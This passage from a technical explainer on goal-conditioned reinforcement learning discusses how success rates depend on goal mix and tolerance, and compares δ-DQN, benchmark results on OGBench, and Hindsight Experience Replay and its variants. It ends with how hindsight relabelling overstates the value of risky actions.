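The same problem affects training curves when the mix of goals changes. If B improves to 90% on nearby goals and 60% on distant ones while the share of distant goals rises from 20% to 80%, its average success rate falls from 74% to 66%. Someone watching only the average would conclude that the agent had got worse.

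Giving every goal equal weight is still a choice about how much each task counts. Matthews and colleagues test agents in a survival game where the goals include holding different amounts of the same item. If a designer lists nine goals for different amounts of wood and one for making a sword, collecting wood counts nine times as much as making the sword.

### The effect of the tolerance

Changing the tolerance can also change which of two agents succeeds more often. For example, two robot arms might try to place an object on a point on a table. The first always places it near the point, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 cm in each direction. The second drops the object far away on every other attempt, but its error on the rest has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm in each direction. With a tolerance of 5 cm, the first arm succeeds almost every time and the second half the time.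 With a tolerance of 0.5 cm, the first succeeds 12% of the time and the second 20%. The two arms succeed equally often at a tolerance of about 1.1 cm.

Making the tolerance stricter also makes rewards rarer, and the number of dimensions determines how quickly. Blier and Ollivier note that in a noisy n-dimensional space, the chance of landing within a small distance ε of a goal is proportional to εⁿ, as is the volume of a ball of radius ε. Halving ε therefore divides the chance by 4 when n = 2 and by 64 when n = 6. This rule holds only when ε is small compared with the noise. The first arm's success rate hardly changes when the tolerance goes from 10 cm to 5 cm, but it falls to nearly a quarter, from 11.8% to 3.1%, when the tolerance goes from 0.5 cm to 0.25 cm.

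The absolute probabilities are even more discouraging for a learner that starts by moving at random. The table gives the probability that one random position lies within ε of the goal in a space whose sides all have length 1 and whose opposite sides join up.

| Tolerance | 2 dimensions | 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 194,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 127 | 1 in 12.4 million |

In Blier and Ollivier's experiments with noisy spaces of this shape, the UVFA agent failed to learn in six dimensions. Better exploration alone would not solve this problem, since the space is too large for any trajectory to cover.

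In a noisy environment, even the best policy's return shrinks towards zero as the tolerance ε does, so a low return may reflect a strict tolerance rather than a poor agent. In a deterministic environment where ten correct actions put the agent exactly on the goal, the optimal value stays the same however small ε is. But a learner that explores with random continuous actions still finds the reward with probability proportional to εⁿ, so when ε is small it almost never sees the reward, even though a high return is possible.

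### Taking the tolerance to zero

Blier and Ollivier's solution is to let the tolerance go all the way to zero and work out what the return becomes.

The first step is to divide the reward by λ(ε), the volume of a ball of radius ε in the goal space. In two dimensions, halving the tolerance ε makes success about four times rarer but quadruples the reward for each success, so the expected reward approaches a limit as ε shrinks instead of vanishing. For the first robot arm, the success rate divided by the area of the target is 0.150 per square centimetre at a tolerance of 0.5 cm, 0.157 at 0.25 cm and 0.159 in the limit.

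This limit is a probability density, no longer a success rate. It measures how tightly the arm's outcomes cluster at the goal. The second arm's density is 0.318, twice the first arm's, even though it misses completely half the time. A researcher who compared the arms by this return would prefer the second, which is a poor choice if a drop far from the target breaks something.

The rescaled reward itself becomes what mathematicians call a Dirac measure:

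R(s, dg) = δ_φ(s)(dg)

Here dg is a tiny region of the goal space. The reward is 1 if the region contains the achieved goal φ(s) and 0 otherwise. The value of a region is then the discounted time the agent is expected to spend in it, and dividing by the region's size gives a density of reached goals. Lei and colleagues similarly show that, for exact goals the agent can't leave, (1 − γ)V is the discounted probability of being at the goal in the future.

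Rescaling doesn't by itself help an agent learn. In the six-dimensional example with ε = 0.1, a random position would earn a reward of about 194,000 once in 194,000 tries and nothing otherwise. The average is correct, but a learner would wait as long for its first reward as it would without rescaling. In the limit, the average can be calculated without waiting, because the Dirac reward for any state s is concentrated on a single goal, φ(s), which the algorithm knows as soon as the agent reaches s.

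### How δ-DQN uses the density

Blier and Ollivier built this calculation into a version of DQN called δ-DQN. In its simplest form, with a table of estimates q(s, a, g), the algorithm makes two changes after each transition from s to s′:

q(s, a, φ(s)) ← q(s, a, φ(s)) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η[γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g)]

The learning rate η sets the size of the changes, and g is a goal drawn at random, independently of the transition. The first line raises the estimate for the goal that the agent has just achieved, whatever goal it was pursuing. The second line is an ordinary Q-learning update without a reward. It passes value back from the next state and otherwise pulls the estimate down.

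The first line raises the estimates, but the second eventually balances it. Suppose there are 100 equally likely goals and γ = 0, so only the current state's reward counts. The estimate q for the achieved goal rises by η on every visit. On one visit in 100, the algorithm also draws that goal for the second line, which lowers q by ηq. The two effects cancel on average when q = 100. The true Q-value is 1, so q is 100 times too large to be read as a return.

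In general, q is the true value divided by the probability, or probability density, of drawing that goal. For a fixed goal, this divisor is the same for every state and action, so the action with the highest q also has the highest true value, which is all the agent needs to choose its actions. But q can rank different goals wrongly. Suppose the algorithm draws one goal 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and their true values are 0.6 and 0.2. The estimates are then 0.67 and 2, so the goal with the lower true value appears three times as valuable as the other. The estimates are guaranteed to rank goals correctly only if all goals are equally likely.

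In the experiments, δ-DQN learned the six-dimensional task that UVFA had failed to learn. It also handled a highly random environment in which Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), the standard relabelling method, learned the wrong behaviour. But HER was more efficient wherever it worked. Above 15 dimensions, δ-DQN failed while HER could still learn. δ-DQN also failed to learn to push a cube with a robot arm, a task that HER solves easily. The arm often pushed the cube by accident, so a lack of relevant experience didn't cause this failure.

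Blier and Ollivier suggest two explanations. One is that the density can be enormous near the goal and tiny elsewhere, and it is hard for a neural network to be accurate at both scales. The other is that the second update uses goals unrelated to the current state, so the reward spreads slowly and noisily to earlier states. The infinitely sparse limit makes the return well defined in a noisy space, but it hasn't produced a practical replacement for HER.

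### What current benchmarks average over

Researchers now often test goal-conditioned agents on *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated mazes, robot-arm tasks and drawing tasks. The agents learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without rewards. Each task has five fixed pairs of start state and goal. Evaluators run several episodes per pair, with small random changes to the start and goal, and average the success rates over the five goals and several seeds. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) is among the later papers that follow this protocol.

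The test is much narrower than the training objective. Agents are supposed to learn to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible, but the score covers only five goals and ignores speed, apart from the time limit. Park and colleagues also aimed to include, for each type of task, at least one on which the best existing method succeeded in 20–30% of attempts. An average over the benchmark therefore depends partly on how hard they chose to make it.

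Jeon and Lee report some of the highest recent scores, on five of the longest and hardest tasks. Their method, DCRL, uses the identity γᵐ⁺ⁿ = γᵐγⁿ, so the value of a recorded path is the product of the values of its two halves. It splits each path in half repeatedly until only single steps remain, then learns the values of short pieces before those of the longer pieces that contain them. A path of 1,024 steps needs only ten levels of splitting. A second update combines pieces of different recorded paths to find shorter routes. On the humanoid maze, reversing the order of learning reduced the success rate from 93% to 18%.

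The table compares DCRL with two earlier methods, SHARSA and TRL. SHARSA, the best earlier method, sets intermediate goals. TRL, like DCRL, combines the values of shorter paths.

| Task | DCRL | SHARSA | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot in a giant maze | 93% | 42% | 79% |
| 20-button puzzle | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| 24-button puzzle | 87% | 55% | 51% |
| Arranging four cubes | 37% | 74% | 0% |
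| Arranging eight cubes | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Average | 64% | 55% | 45% |

DCRL has the best average, but SHARSA is better at both cube tasks. If cube tasks made up more than about 57% of the benchmark instead of 40%, and the scores within each group stayed the same, SHARSA would have the higher average.

Success rates for individual goals are more informative than the average. DCRL scores 5% on the eight-cube task because it succeeds 23% of the time on one goal and never on the other four. An older method called IQL scores 20% on the 20-button puzzle because it always reaches one goal and never the others. An agent that reached each goal 20% of the time would have the same score, but its pass@10 would be 89%, while IQL's is 20%. On the four-cube task, IQL leads another method, SAC+BC, by 41% to 39%, but without the first goal IQL trails by 27% to 34%.

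Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the task has the same name. In 2024, the best method that Park and colleagues tested on the giant humanoid maze succeeded 12% of the time. Jeon and Lee reported 93%, but they used a much larger dataset and gave the agent only the two coordinates of its destination, while the original test gave it a complete target state. Contrastive RL, which both papers tested, rose from 3% to 62%, so better algorithms account for only part of the increase from 12% to 93%.

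Some papers use OGBench without testing goal-conditioned agents. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses a variant that fixes one goal and adds a matching reward to the data. Each agent learns a single task, so the scores don't measure whether one agent can reach many goals. Other papers report relative gains. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) tunes one setting separately for each environment and reports an average improvement of 32% over contrastive RL across 21 environments. A relative gain of that size could mean a rise from 3% to 4% or from 60% to 79%.

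None of the five tasks in the table involves random outcomes, and DCRL assumes there are none. OGBench also has mazes with teleporters, which send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of them a dead end. In the 2024 tests, a method called HIQL guided a four-legged robot through an ordinary large maze 91% of the time, but through a maze of the same size with teleporters only 42% of the time. Contrastive RL dropped less, from 83% to 53%. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to HIQL's value estimates, which are biased towards lucky outcomes. A high average on the deterministic tasks is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would choose between the risky action and the safe route.

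In Matthews and colleagues' benchmark, CraftaxGC, the goals are conditions such as standing next to a tree or making a diamond pickaxe. The benchmark uses a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, so asking the agent to reach an exact state would make no sense. One state can satisfy several goals. The full game has 512 goals and a simpler version has 136. The score is the average success rate over all the goals.

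Their method, LEO, outputs values for every goal at once and updates all of them after each step. With 512 goals, this is only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time. LEO beat the standard goal-conditioned methods on the larger set of goals but not on the smaller one. It did well on hard goals and sometimes worse on easy ones, probably because the network has to output values for every goal without receiving the commanded goal as an input. Matthews and colleagues then used LEO to guide a second network that does receive the commanded goal, and the combination did well on both sets. The two sets belong to different versions of the game, so the mix of easy and hard goals may not be the only reason LEO lost its advantage on the smaller one.

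## Learning from failed attempts by changing the goal afterwards

An agent that misses its goal still ends up somewhere, and its actions show how to get there. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey shot that misses the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their 2017 algorithm, Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), stores each attempt with the goal the agent was pursuing and again with goals it happened to reach. The agent then has successes to learn from even if it has never reached a goal it was given. Because the stored rewards include these successes, they don't measure how well the agent reaches the goals it is given.

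### One failed episode

The simplest task in the 2017 paper is flipping bits. The state is a string of zeros and ones, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a target string. The reward is 0 for a step that produces the target and −1 for any other step. An episode has as many steps as the string has bits. Suppose the string has four bits and starts at 0000, the commanded goal is 1111, and the agent flips bit 2, bit 1, bit 1 again and then bit 3. HER handles the episode as follows.

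1. The policy acts for four steps with 1111 as its goal input.
2. The algorithm stores the four transitions with the goal 1111. All of them have a reward of −1.
3. It chooses one or more additional goals. In the simplest version there is only one, the goal that the agent achieved at the end of the episode, which is 0110.
4. It recomputes each transition's reward for the new goal and stores the transition again with that goal and reward. The states and actions stay the same.
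5. It draws random batches from the buffer, which now contains both versions, and trains on them with the ordinary updates of an off-policy algorithm such as DQN.

| Step | Transition | Reward for 1111 | Reward for 0110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 → 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0100 → 1100 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1100 → 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0100 → 0110 | −1 | 0 |

In step 4, flipping bit 3 at 0100 produced 0110, so that action is worth 0 for the goal 0110 if the task ends there. Step 1 also led to 0100, so its Q-learning target for the same goal becomes −1 + γ × 0 = −1. This is the correct value for the first step of the shortest route, which flips bits 2 and 3. The agent never took that route; it reached 0110 in four steps, with an undiscounted return of −3.

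A method that valued step 1 by everything that followed it would use −3, even though the detour in steps 2 and 3 came from a policy pursuing a different goal. HER therefore needs an off-policy algorithm. Plappert and colleagues note that relabelled data are much further off-policy than ordinary replay data, which come from a slightly older version of the same policy. Multi-step returns, which add up several recorded rewards before using an estimate, don't work with relabelled data unless the algorithm corrects for the change of goal.

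### What relabelling requires

HER assumes that the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. Flipping bit 3 has the same result whatever the target is. The assumption would fail if the goal were a solid post on a table, because a puck that slid through an empty spot would have bounced off a post there.

The algorithm must also be able to tell which goal a state achieves and compute the reward for any goal. This is easy when the goal is a position for a box, because the achieved goal is the box's current position. Plappert and colleagues built both functions into the software for their robot tasks. Every observation includes the commanded goal and the achieved goal, and a program can request the reward for any other goal. If people rated each attempt instead, they would have to rate it again for each new goal.

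Standard HER also assumes that each state achieves exactly one goal, which isn't true in the survival game that Matthews and colleagues use.

### Choosing the new goals

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four strategies for choosing the additional goals:

- *final* uses the goal achieved in the last state of the episode
- *future* uses k random states that the agent visited later in the same episode
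- *episode* uses k random states from anywhere in the same episode
- *random* uses k random states from the whole of training so far

For step 3 in the example, *future* can pick only 0100 or 0110, while *episode* can also pick 1100, the state the agent was leaving. In the paper's robot-arm tasks, the agent learned to push a box and to lift one almost perfectly with every strategy except *random*. Only with *future* did it also learn to slide a puck to an out-of-reach target almost perfectly, and *future* worked best with k at 4 or 8.

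With k = 4, 80% of the transitions in the buffer have a substituted goal, and with k = 8 about 89% do. Performance fell at higher values of k, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute to having too few transitions with their original goals.

### The 2017 results

Without HER, DQN could solve the bit-flipping task for strings of up to 13 bits (8,192 possible states). With HER, it solved strings of up to 50 bits (about 10¹⁵ states). No agent could visit more than a tiny fraction of those states, so better exploration wouldn't have been enough. HER works because the network can generalize from the goals it has reached to goals it has never seen.

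DDPG alone solved none of the three robot-arm tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states brought some progress, but only on the sliding task. With HER and the *future* strategy, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. HER also helped when every episode had the same commanded goal, although the agents learned faster when the goals varied. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore recommend training on many goals even if only one matters.

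The lifting policy also ran on a real robot, where it succeeded in two out of five attempts. It had trained on exact positions, but the real robot had to estimate the box's position from camera images. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm added to the observations, it succeeded in five out of five. With so few attempts, a policy that works 60% of the time would still get a perfect score in about 8% of such tests.

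### Sparse and dense rewards with HER

One might expect HER to work even better with a reward that also measures distance from the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this by replacing the binary reward with

r = λdᵖ − d′ᵖ

where d and d′ are the object's distances from the target before and after the step. With λ = 0 the agent pays for the remaining distance, and with λ = 1 it earns a reward for reducing it. They tried powers p of 1 and 2. DDPG failed on all three tasks with every version, with or without HER.

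They suggest two causes. First, these rewards differ greatly from the success condition, which only requires the object to be close enough at the end. Second, the rewards penalize clumsy attempts, which can discourage exploration. Some of their agents learned not to touch the box at all.

For example, suppose a box starts 20 cm from its target and the arm reaches it after 20 of the 50 steps. In half of the attempts the arm then puts the box on the target, and in the other half it knocks the box to 60 cm from the target. With λ = 0, p = 1 and distances in metres, the undiscounted return is −4 for a success and −22 for a failure, or −13 on average. Leaving the box alone has a higher return of −10. With the binary reward, trying has the higher return, averaging −35 compared with −50 for leaving the box alone.

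When Plappert and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2018, HER did learn from a dense reward on the robot-arm tasks, but it still did better with the sparse one. They offered two explanations: a sparse reward gives the value network a simpler function to learn, and it leaves the agent freer to choose a strategy. Neither paper isolates which change between the two experiments explains the different results with dense rewards.

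### What relabelling does to the numbers

With the *final* strategy, the buffer holds two copies of every episode, and the relabelled copy always ends in success. If the agent reaches the commanded goal in a fraction p of its episodes, a fraction (1 + p)/2 of the copies end in success. An agent that never reaches the commanded goal therefore has a 50% success rate in the buffer.

An arm that never touches the box can get an even higher relabelled return. The achieved goal is the position of the box, so if the box never moves, the relabelled goal is satisfied from the first step and the relabelled copy has a return of 0, the highest possible. Andrychowicz and colleagues discard commanded goals that are already satisfied at the start, but their published algorithm has no such check for relabelled goals.

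The mix of goals in the buffer also changes as the agent improves. Early in training, the agent moves almost at random and reaches only easy goals. Later it reaches harder ones, which enter the buffer too. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the difficulty rises without anyone planning it.

As with commanded goals, a changing mix of relabelled goals can make an improving agent look worse. Suppose these goals are typically 5 steps away early in training and 30 steps away later. At γ = 0.98, with a reward of −1 per step until arrival and 0 afterwards, the correct values are about −3.9 and −22.2. The average predicted value over the buffer would fall steeply even if every prediction were accurate and the agent could reach more goals than before.

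Researchers need separate test episodes with commanded goals and no relabelling to tell whether the agent is improving. Plappert and colleagues ran such tests after every training epoch. When outcomes depend on chance, relabelling can also distort what the agent learns, because choosing goals after seeing the outcome can make risky actions look better than they are.

### Which task was this behaviour good for?

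HER changes only the goal, but many tasks also involve preferences about speed, energy or safety. In *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) extended relabelling to any set of reward functions. They showed that the best way to relabel an attempt is to use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from observed behaviour which reward the agent was probably maximizing. The attempt is relabelled with that reward, even though the agent was really trying to do something else.

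Their formula gives the probability of assigning task ψ to a recorded trajectory τ, which is a sequence of states and actions:

q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ))

p(ψ) is how often task ψ comes up, and R_ψ(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ on that task. Z(ψ) is the sum of exp(R_ψ(τ)) over all trajectories, weighted by how readily the environment produces them. It is large for tasks on which high rewards are easy to get.

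The formula comes from a version of reinforcement learning in which the ideal agent follows each trajectory with a probability that grows exponentially with its return. Eysenbach and colleagues measured the mismatch between the pairs of tasks and trajectories in the data and the pairs that ideal agents would produce. Ordinary training reduces this mismatch by changing the trajectories while the tasks stay fixed, whereas relabelling changes the tasks instead. The best relabelling can't increase the mismatch, because keeping the original tasks is always an option, but this doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on the relabelled data will be better.

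The Z term prevents all the data from being relabelled with easy tasks. Suppose two tasks are equally common and only two trajectories are possible, which the environment is equally likely to produce.

| | Return on task A | Return on task B | Task with highest return | Task chosen by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1 | 10 | 2 | A | A (95% probability) |
| Trajectory 2 | 8 | 5 | A | B (89% probability) |

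Trajectory 2 earns more on A than on B, but it is a poor attempt at A and a good attempt at B. Raw returns don't show this because the two tasks' rewards have different scales. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by adding a constant to the reward for one of several running tasks. The constant made no difference when their method included Z, but without Z the method assigned too much of the data to that task and performed poorly.

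Relabelling with the final state, as in the simplest version of HER, is a special case of the general method. If the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere but the goal and 0 otherwise, the final state is the only goal with a nonzero probability. On six goal-reaching tasks, the general method learned at least as fast as relabelling with final, future or random goals. Final-state relabelling was worse than random relabelling on some of these tasks. When Eysenbach and colleagues made the rewards much sparser on two tasks, only the general method learned. In practice, the general method only approximates the formula because it has to estimate Z from a batch of stored experience.

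*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) handles the difference in scale between tasks' returns by ranking trajectories. The method draws a random set of candidate tasks and calculates the returns of the new trajectory and the agent's recent trajectories on each one. It then assigns the new trajectory to the task on which it outperforms the largest share of the recent ones. A version that needs less computation chooses the task on which the trajectory's return most exceeds the value network's prediction.

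In one of Li and colleagues' environments, the agent has to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle and saving energy. HER can change the position of the target but not the obstacle or the weight on energy. If the agent takes a curved path, Li and colleagues' method also places an imaginary obstacle inside the curve, which makes the detour worthwhile. The method did better than HER in both environments where HER could be used, and better than the methods without selective relabelling in all five, with ten seeds each.

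Li and colleagues tested the labels directly by running a trained agent on 1,000 random tasks and checking whether each method could recover the task from the agent's behaviour. Ranking came fairly close, but choosing the task with the highest raw return did poorly. The version that needs less computation was slightly more precise than ranking for most tasks but failed when the weight on energy was large, probably because the value network didn't distinguish those tasks. Ranking only compares a trajectory with the agent's own recent attempts, and early in training even the best of them may be bad.

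### Relabelling for on-policy methods

Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when a high return follows it. They are usually on-policy, but in relabelled data the actions come from the policy's behaviour under a different goal. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, correct for this by multiplying each reward by

∏ π(aₖ | sₖ, new goal) / π(aₖ | sₖ, commanded goal)

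where the product covers all the actions up to that reward. Behaviour that would have been more likely under the new goal counts for more, and behaviour that would have been less likely counts for less. This gives the correct gradient on average.

However, the product can become extremely large or small. If each action is 20% less likely under the new goal, the weight is 0.33 after five steps but only 0.000014 after 50. Rauber and colleagues found the exact version unstable, so they divided each weight by the total weight across the batch. This introduces some bias but reduces the variation.

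With 8 bits to flip, ordinary policy gradients learned the task, but the hindsight version learned it more than 400 batches sooner. With 16 bits, the ordinary method never did better than chance, while the hindsight version learned reliably. The hindsight version also learned to push a block with a simulated robot arm, which the ordinary method didn't. On a version of Ms. Pac-Man, it learned faster at first but ended with worse policies. Rauber and colleagues had used only three of up to 28 achieved goals per episode there to save computing time. With smaller batches and all the goals, the hindsight version did better.

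### Getting more out of each episode

GCHR, which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds two terms to HER's training objective to learn more from the same experience. The first makes the policy more likely, when given a goal the agent has achieved before, to repeat an action that led to it. The second averages the actions that an older copy of the policy would choose for several goals the agent visited during an episode, and pulls the policy for the commanded goal towards this average.

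The second term can help the agent choose actions for goals it has never reached, provided the visited goals are useful intermediate goals. Lei and colleagues assume that all states that achieve the same goal are about equally good starting points for reaching other goals. This assumption is plausible for a box at rest, but less so for a sliding puck, which can pass through the same position at different speeds.

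The table shows success rates over five seeds. SAC is another off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, and GCHR is built on it.

| Method | Push a box | Lift a box | Position five fingertips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 7.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| DDPG with HER | 10.2% | 15.3% | 23.4% |
| SAC with HER | 9.4% | 10.8% | 17.6% |
| GCHR | 60.5% | 35.4% | 75.5% |

DDPG with HER solved a very similar pushing task almost perfectly in 2017, so its 10.2% here probably reflects a much shorter training run. The table is therefore better evidence of how fast each method learns than of what it can eventually do. When Lei and colleagues removed each term in turn, the one based on visited goals mattered more. GCHR also had the highest success rates when they added random noise to the pushing arm's actions, while methods that only imitate relabelled behaviour were very sensitive to the noise.

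LEO (Matthews et al., May 2026) learns about all goals at once, so it avoids HER's careful choice of goals. With 512 goals, this approach was 264 times faster than making 512 relabelled copies of each transition and training on them separately. On the full version of the survival game, LEO beat the standard methods, while adding HER to one of them helped only slightly.

Matthews and colleagues' results on collecting coal show how an agent can learn to reach on command a goal it first reached by accident. On its own, a standard network that takes the commanded goal as an input never learned this task. LEO learned early to collect coal, though not reliably. When the researchers combined the two networks, LEO's occasional successes gave the standard network examples to learn from, and the standard network then performed much better than LEO.

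Training on data this far off-policy can also make value estimates grow without limit. LEO's estimates often did until Matthews and colleagues restricted them to between 0 and 1, the range of possible returns. Andrychowicz and colleagues had similarly kept HER's training targets between −50 and 0.

LEO only works with a finite list of goals, so Matthews and colleagues replaced the continuous space of positions with a grid when they tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in mazes. LEO beat the other methods in the small maze but performed about as well as HER and contrastive RL in the large one. The researchers commanded only goals that the agents had already reached. This is sensible for training, but the average success rate during training therefore covers a growing and increasingly difficult set of goals.

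### Relabelling instructions for robots

When the goal is a sentence, a program can't simply read off which goal the robot achieved. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) introduces LfH, a method that uses a vision-language model to describe what the robot did. LfH is designed for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

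LfH builds on GRPO, which gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all fail. If the average success rate in a group is below 80%, LfH picks one of the failed attempts and gives the vision-language model its video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model outputs either an instruction that fits what the robot did or a statement that nothing meaningful happened. It then scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, giving a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the outcome is unclear. The whole group gets the same new instruction because GRPO can only compare rewards for the same task.

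For example, a robot told to put a green container in a bowl might put a roll of tape there instead. LfH treats this as a successful attempt at "put the tape in the bowl". The robot learns something about bowls and placing objects, which may later help it with the container.

On simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions, LfH reached GRPO's final level after 6 training steps instead of about 30. Xu and colleagues measured this by the average relative gain over the tasks, which doesn't show the size of the absolute differences. In one group of tasks, the success rate after 20 steps was 29.1% with LfH and 22.8% with GRPO. On a real robot arm learning the container task, LfH raised the success rate from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO.

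Several tests suggest that the new instructions caused the improvement. Rephrasing the original instruction helped only a little, as did using the vision-language model to judge attempts at the original instruction. Random rewards, which also give GRPO reward differences to learn from, had little effect. When Xu and colleagues swapped the new instructions between groups but kept the videos and rewards the same, success at closing a microwave fell from 94% to 0%.

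They also tried the correction from *Hindsight Policy Gradients*. Over their long episodes, the median weight was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and about one in six was too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Training with the full correction did worse than plain GRPO. LfH instead uses only the ratio for the current action, which had a median of 0.94. This is biased because it ignores how the new instruction would have changed the earlier actions.

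A model also judges the rewards for the new instructions, and it can be wrong. Removing its option to answer "nothing" or "unsure" made LfH less effective. The average of these rewards depends on how the model writes and judges instructions, so it can't replace a success rate on the commanded task.

### Using the outcome without changing the reward

In October 2026, Chakrabarti and Indurthi used hindsight in a different way with RELACE, their method for training language-model agents on household chores and online shopping. After an episode, RELACE adds the final observation to the text the agent saw before each action, and the same model recalculates how likely each action was. Actions that become more likely once the outcome is known get a larger share of the credit.

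RELACE computes a ratio for each action by dividing the action's likelihood given the outcome by its likelihood when the outcome isn't considered. It then divides this ratio by the episode's average, limits extreme values, and multiplies the action's discounted return by the result. Suppose an episode has three actions with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and a final reward of 1. Without discounting or limits, the actions' targets are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, whereas their ordinary returns would all be 1. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe these weights as measures of relevance, since they don't show that an action caused the outcome.

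A failed episode with a reward of 0 still has a target of 0 for every action, whatever the ratios are. RELACE therefore can't turn a failure into a success the way HER does, and if every attempt at a task fails, it has nothing to learn from. But the rewards keep their original meaning, so the average reward during training still measures performance on the assigned tasks.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RELACE completed 96.35% of the household tasks and 79.43% of the shopping tasks. The best competing method, GraphGPO, was 3.64 points behind on the household tasks and 0.78 points behind on shopping. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the GraphGPO results from another paper, so small differences in how the two teams trained or tested their agents could explain the narrow gap on shopping.

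## How relabelling overstates the value of risky actions

Hindsight relabelling treats whatever goal the agent reached as the intended one, whether the agent got there by skill or by luck. Suppose a gust of wind carries a thrown ball to a spot the robot wasn't aiming at. Hindsight experience replay (HER) stores the throw as a success for that spot. When the same throw lands somewhere else in calm air, HER stores it as a success for the other place. The data for the first spot therefore include the lucky throw but few or none of the misses, so the throw looks like a reliable way to get the ball there.

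Researchers call this overestimation hindsight bias. The name comes from psychology, where Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people exaggerate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados et al., 2022) describes the overestimation as a survivorship bias and says it makes robots tend to "run red lights".

### The gamble in the replay buffer

On the map with the pit, suppose arriving at G earns 1 and γ = 0.9. The commanded goal is G in every episode, and the episode ends if the agent gets there. The true values are 0.45 for the risky action and 0.59 for the safe one. With the *future* strategy, HER stores each transition once with the goal G and k more times with goals drawn at random from later in the episode.

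If the agent gambles and is lucky, the later states are M and G. On average, half of the k substituted goals are G, so the buffer gains 1 + k/2 copies of the move from S to M with the goal G. If the agent is unlucky, the pit is the only later state. All k substituted goals are then the pit, and only the original copy has the goal G. Good and bad luck are equally common, so among all copies of the risky action with the goal G, the share that leads to M is

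(1 + k/2) / (2 + k/2) = (2 + k) / (4 + k)

The true chance is 1/2. Q-learning averages over the copies it sees, so it values the risky action at 0.9 times this share.

| Relabelled copies (k) | Estimated chance of reaching M | Estimated value of the risky action | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.45 | Safe |
| 1 | 60% | 0.54 | Safe |
| 2 | 67% | 0.60 | Risky |
| 4 | 75% | 0.675 | Risky |
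| 8 | 83% | 0.75 | Risky |

The safe route involves no chance, so its estimated return stays at 0.59. With k = 4, a common setting, the agent learns to take the risky route because it predicts a return of 0.675. It gets 0.45 on average and succeeds 50% of the time, when the safe route would have succeeded every time.

More training doesn't correct the overestimate, because the estimated chance depends only on k. An agent that gambles more often reaches the goal and falls into the pit more often, but the proportions in the buffer stay the same. The *final* strategy, which adds a single relabelled copy, also overestimates the chance. A lucky gamble leaves two copies with the goal G and an unlucky one leaves one, so the estimated chance is 2/3 and the estimated value is 0.60.

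The error is even larger for goals that nobody commands. If the only commanded goal is G, every copy of the risky action with the goal M comes from an episode that reached M, and every copy with the goal "pit" comes from an episode that ended in the pit. The agent therefore learns that the risky action is certain to lead to M and also certain to lead to the pit.

### When relabelling is unbiased

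Blier and Ollivier proved that this bias must appear in some environments and can't appear in others. For the first result, they take any environment with a finite number of states and add an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. If the agent sometimes tries every action and visits every state, HER converges to values that are too high for the added action, in every state where the agent can still move and for every goal.

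The overestimate can be large. Suppose there are 100 states, all equally likely to be commanded as goals, and k = 4. The added action has a 1% chance of reaching any particular goal, but four fifths of the stored copies have a substituted goal, which is always the state where the agent froze. The estimated chance is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 80%. When Blier and Ollivier added such an action to a continuous four-dimensional space, HER learned to take it every time. Ordinary goal-conditioned Q-learning, which doesn't pick goals this way, learned to reach the commanded goals.

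The other theorem covers deterministic environments, where the state and action together determine the next state. If the agent can get from any state to any other and its exploration includes every action, HER's updates are correct on average. If the number of states is also finite, HER can settle only on the true Q-values. These results hold because the goal gives no extra information about an action's outcome once the state and action are known. Relabelling changes how often the algorithm trains on each combination of state, action and goal, but not the outcome of each combination.

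This result explains why HER works so well on simulated robot arms. However, it is about averages, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn the right values in a reasonable time. It also requires the state to contain everything that affects the outcome. If a bridge is sometimes closed and the agent's state doesn't include this, the outcome of trying to cross looks random to the agent, and relabelling will make the bridge look too reliable.

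Blier and Ollivier's proof also suggests a simple way to remove the bias by relabelling each transition only with the goal the agent has already achieved at that moment. That goal doesn't depend on later luck, but it also gives no information about how to reach anything further away, so the original problem of sparse rewards comes back.

### The size of the distortion

Schramm and colleagues derived a formula for how far relabelling distorts the apparent chance of each outcome. Leaving out two further conditions, the goal the agent was pursuing and the number of steps left, it is

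P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

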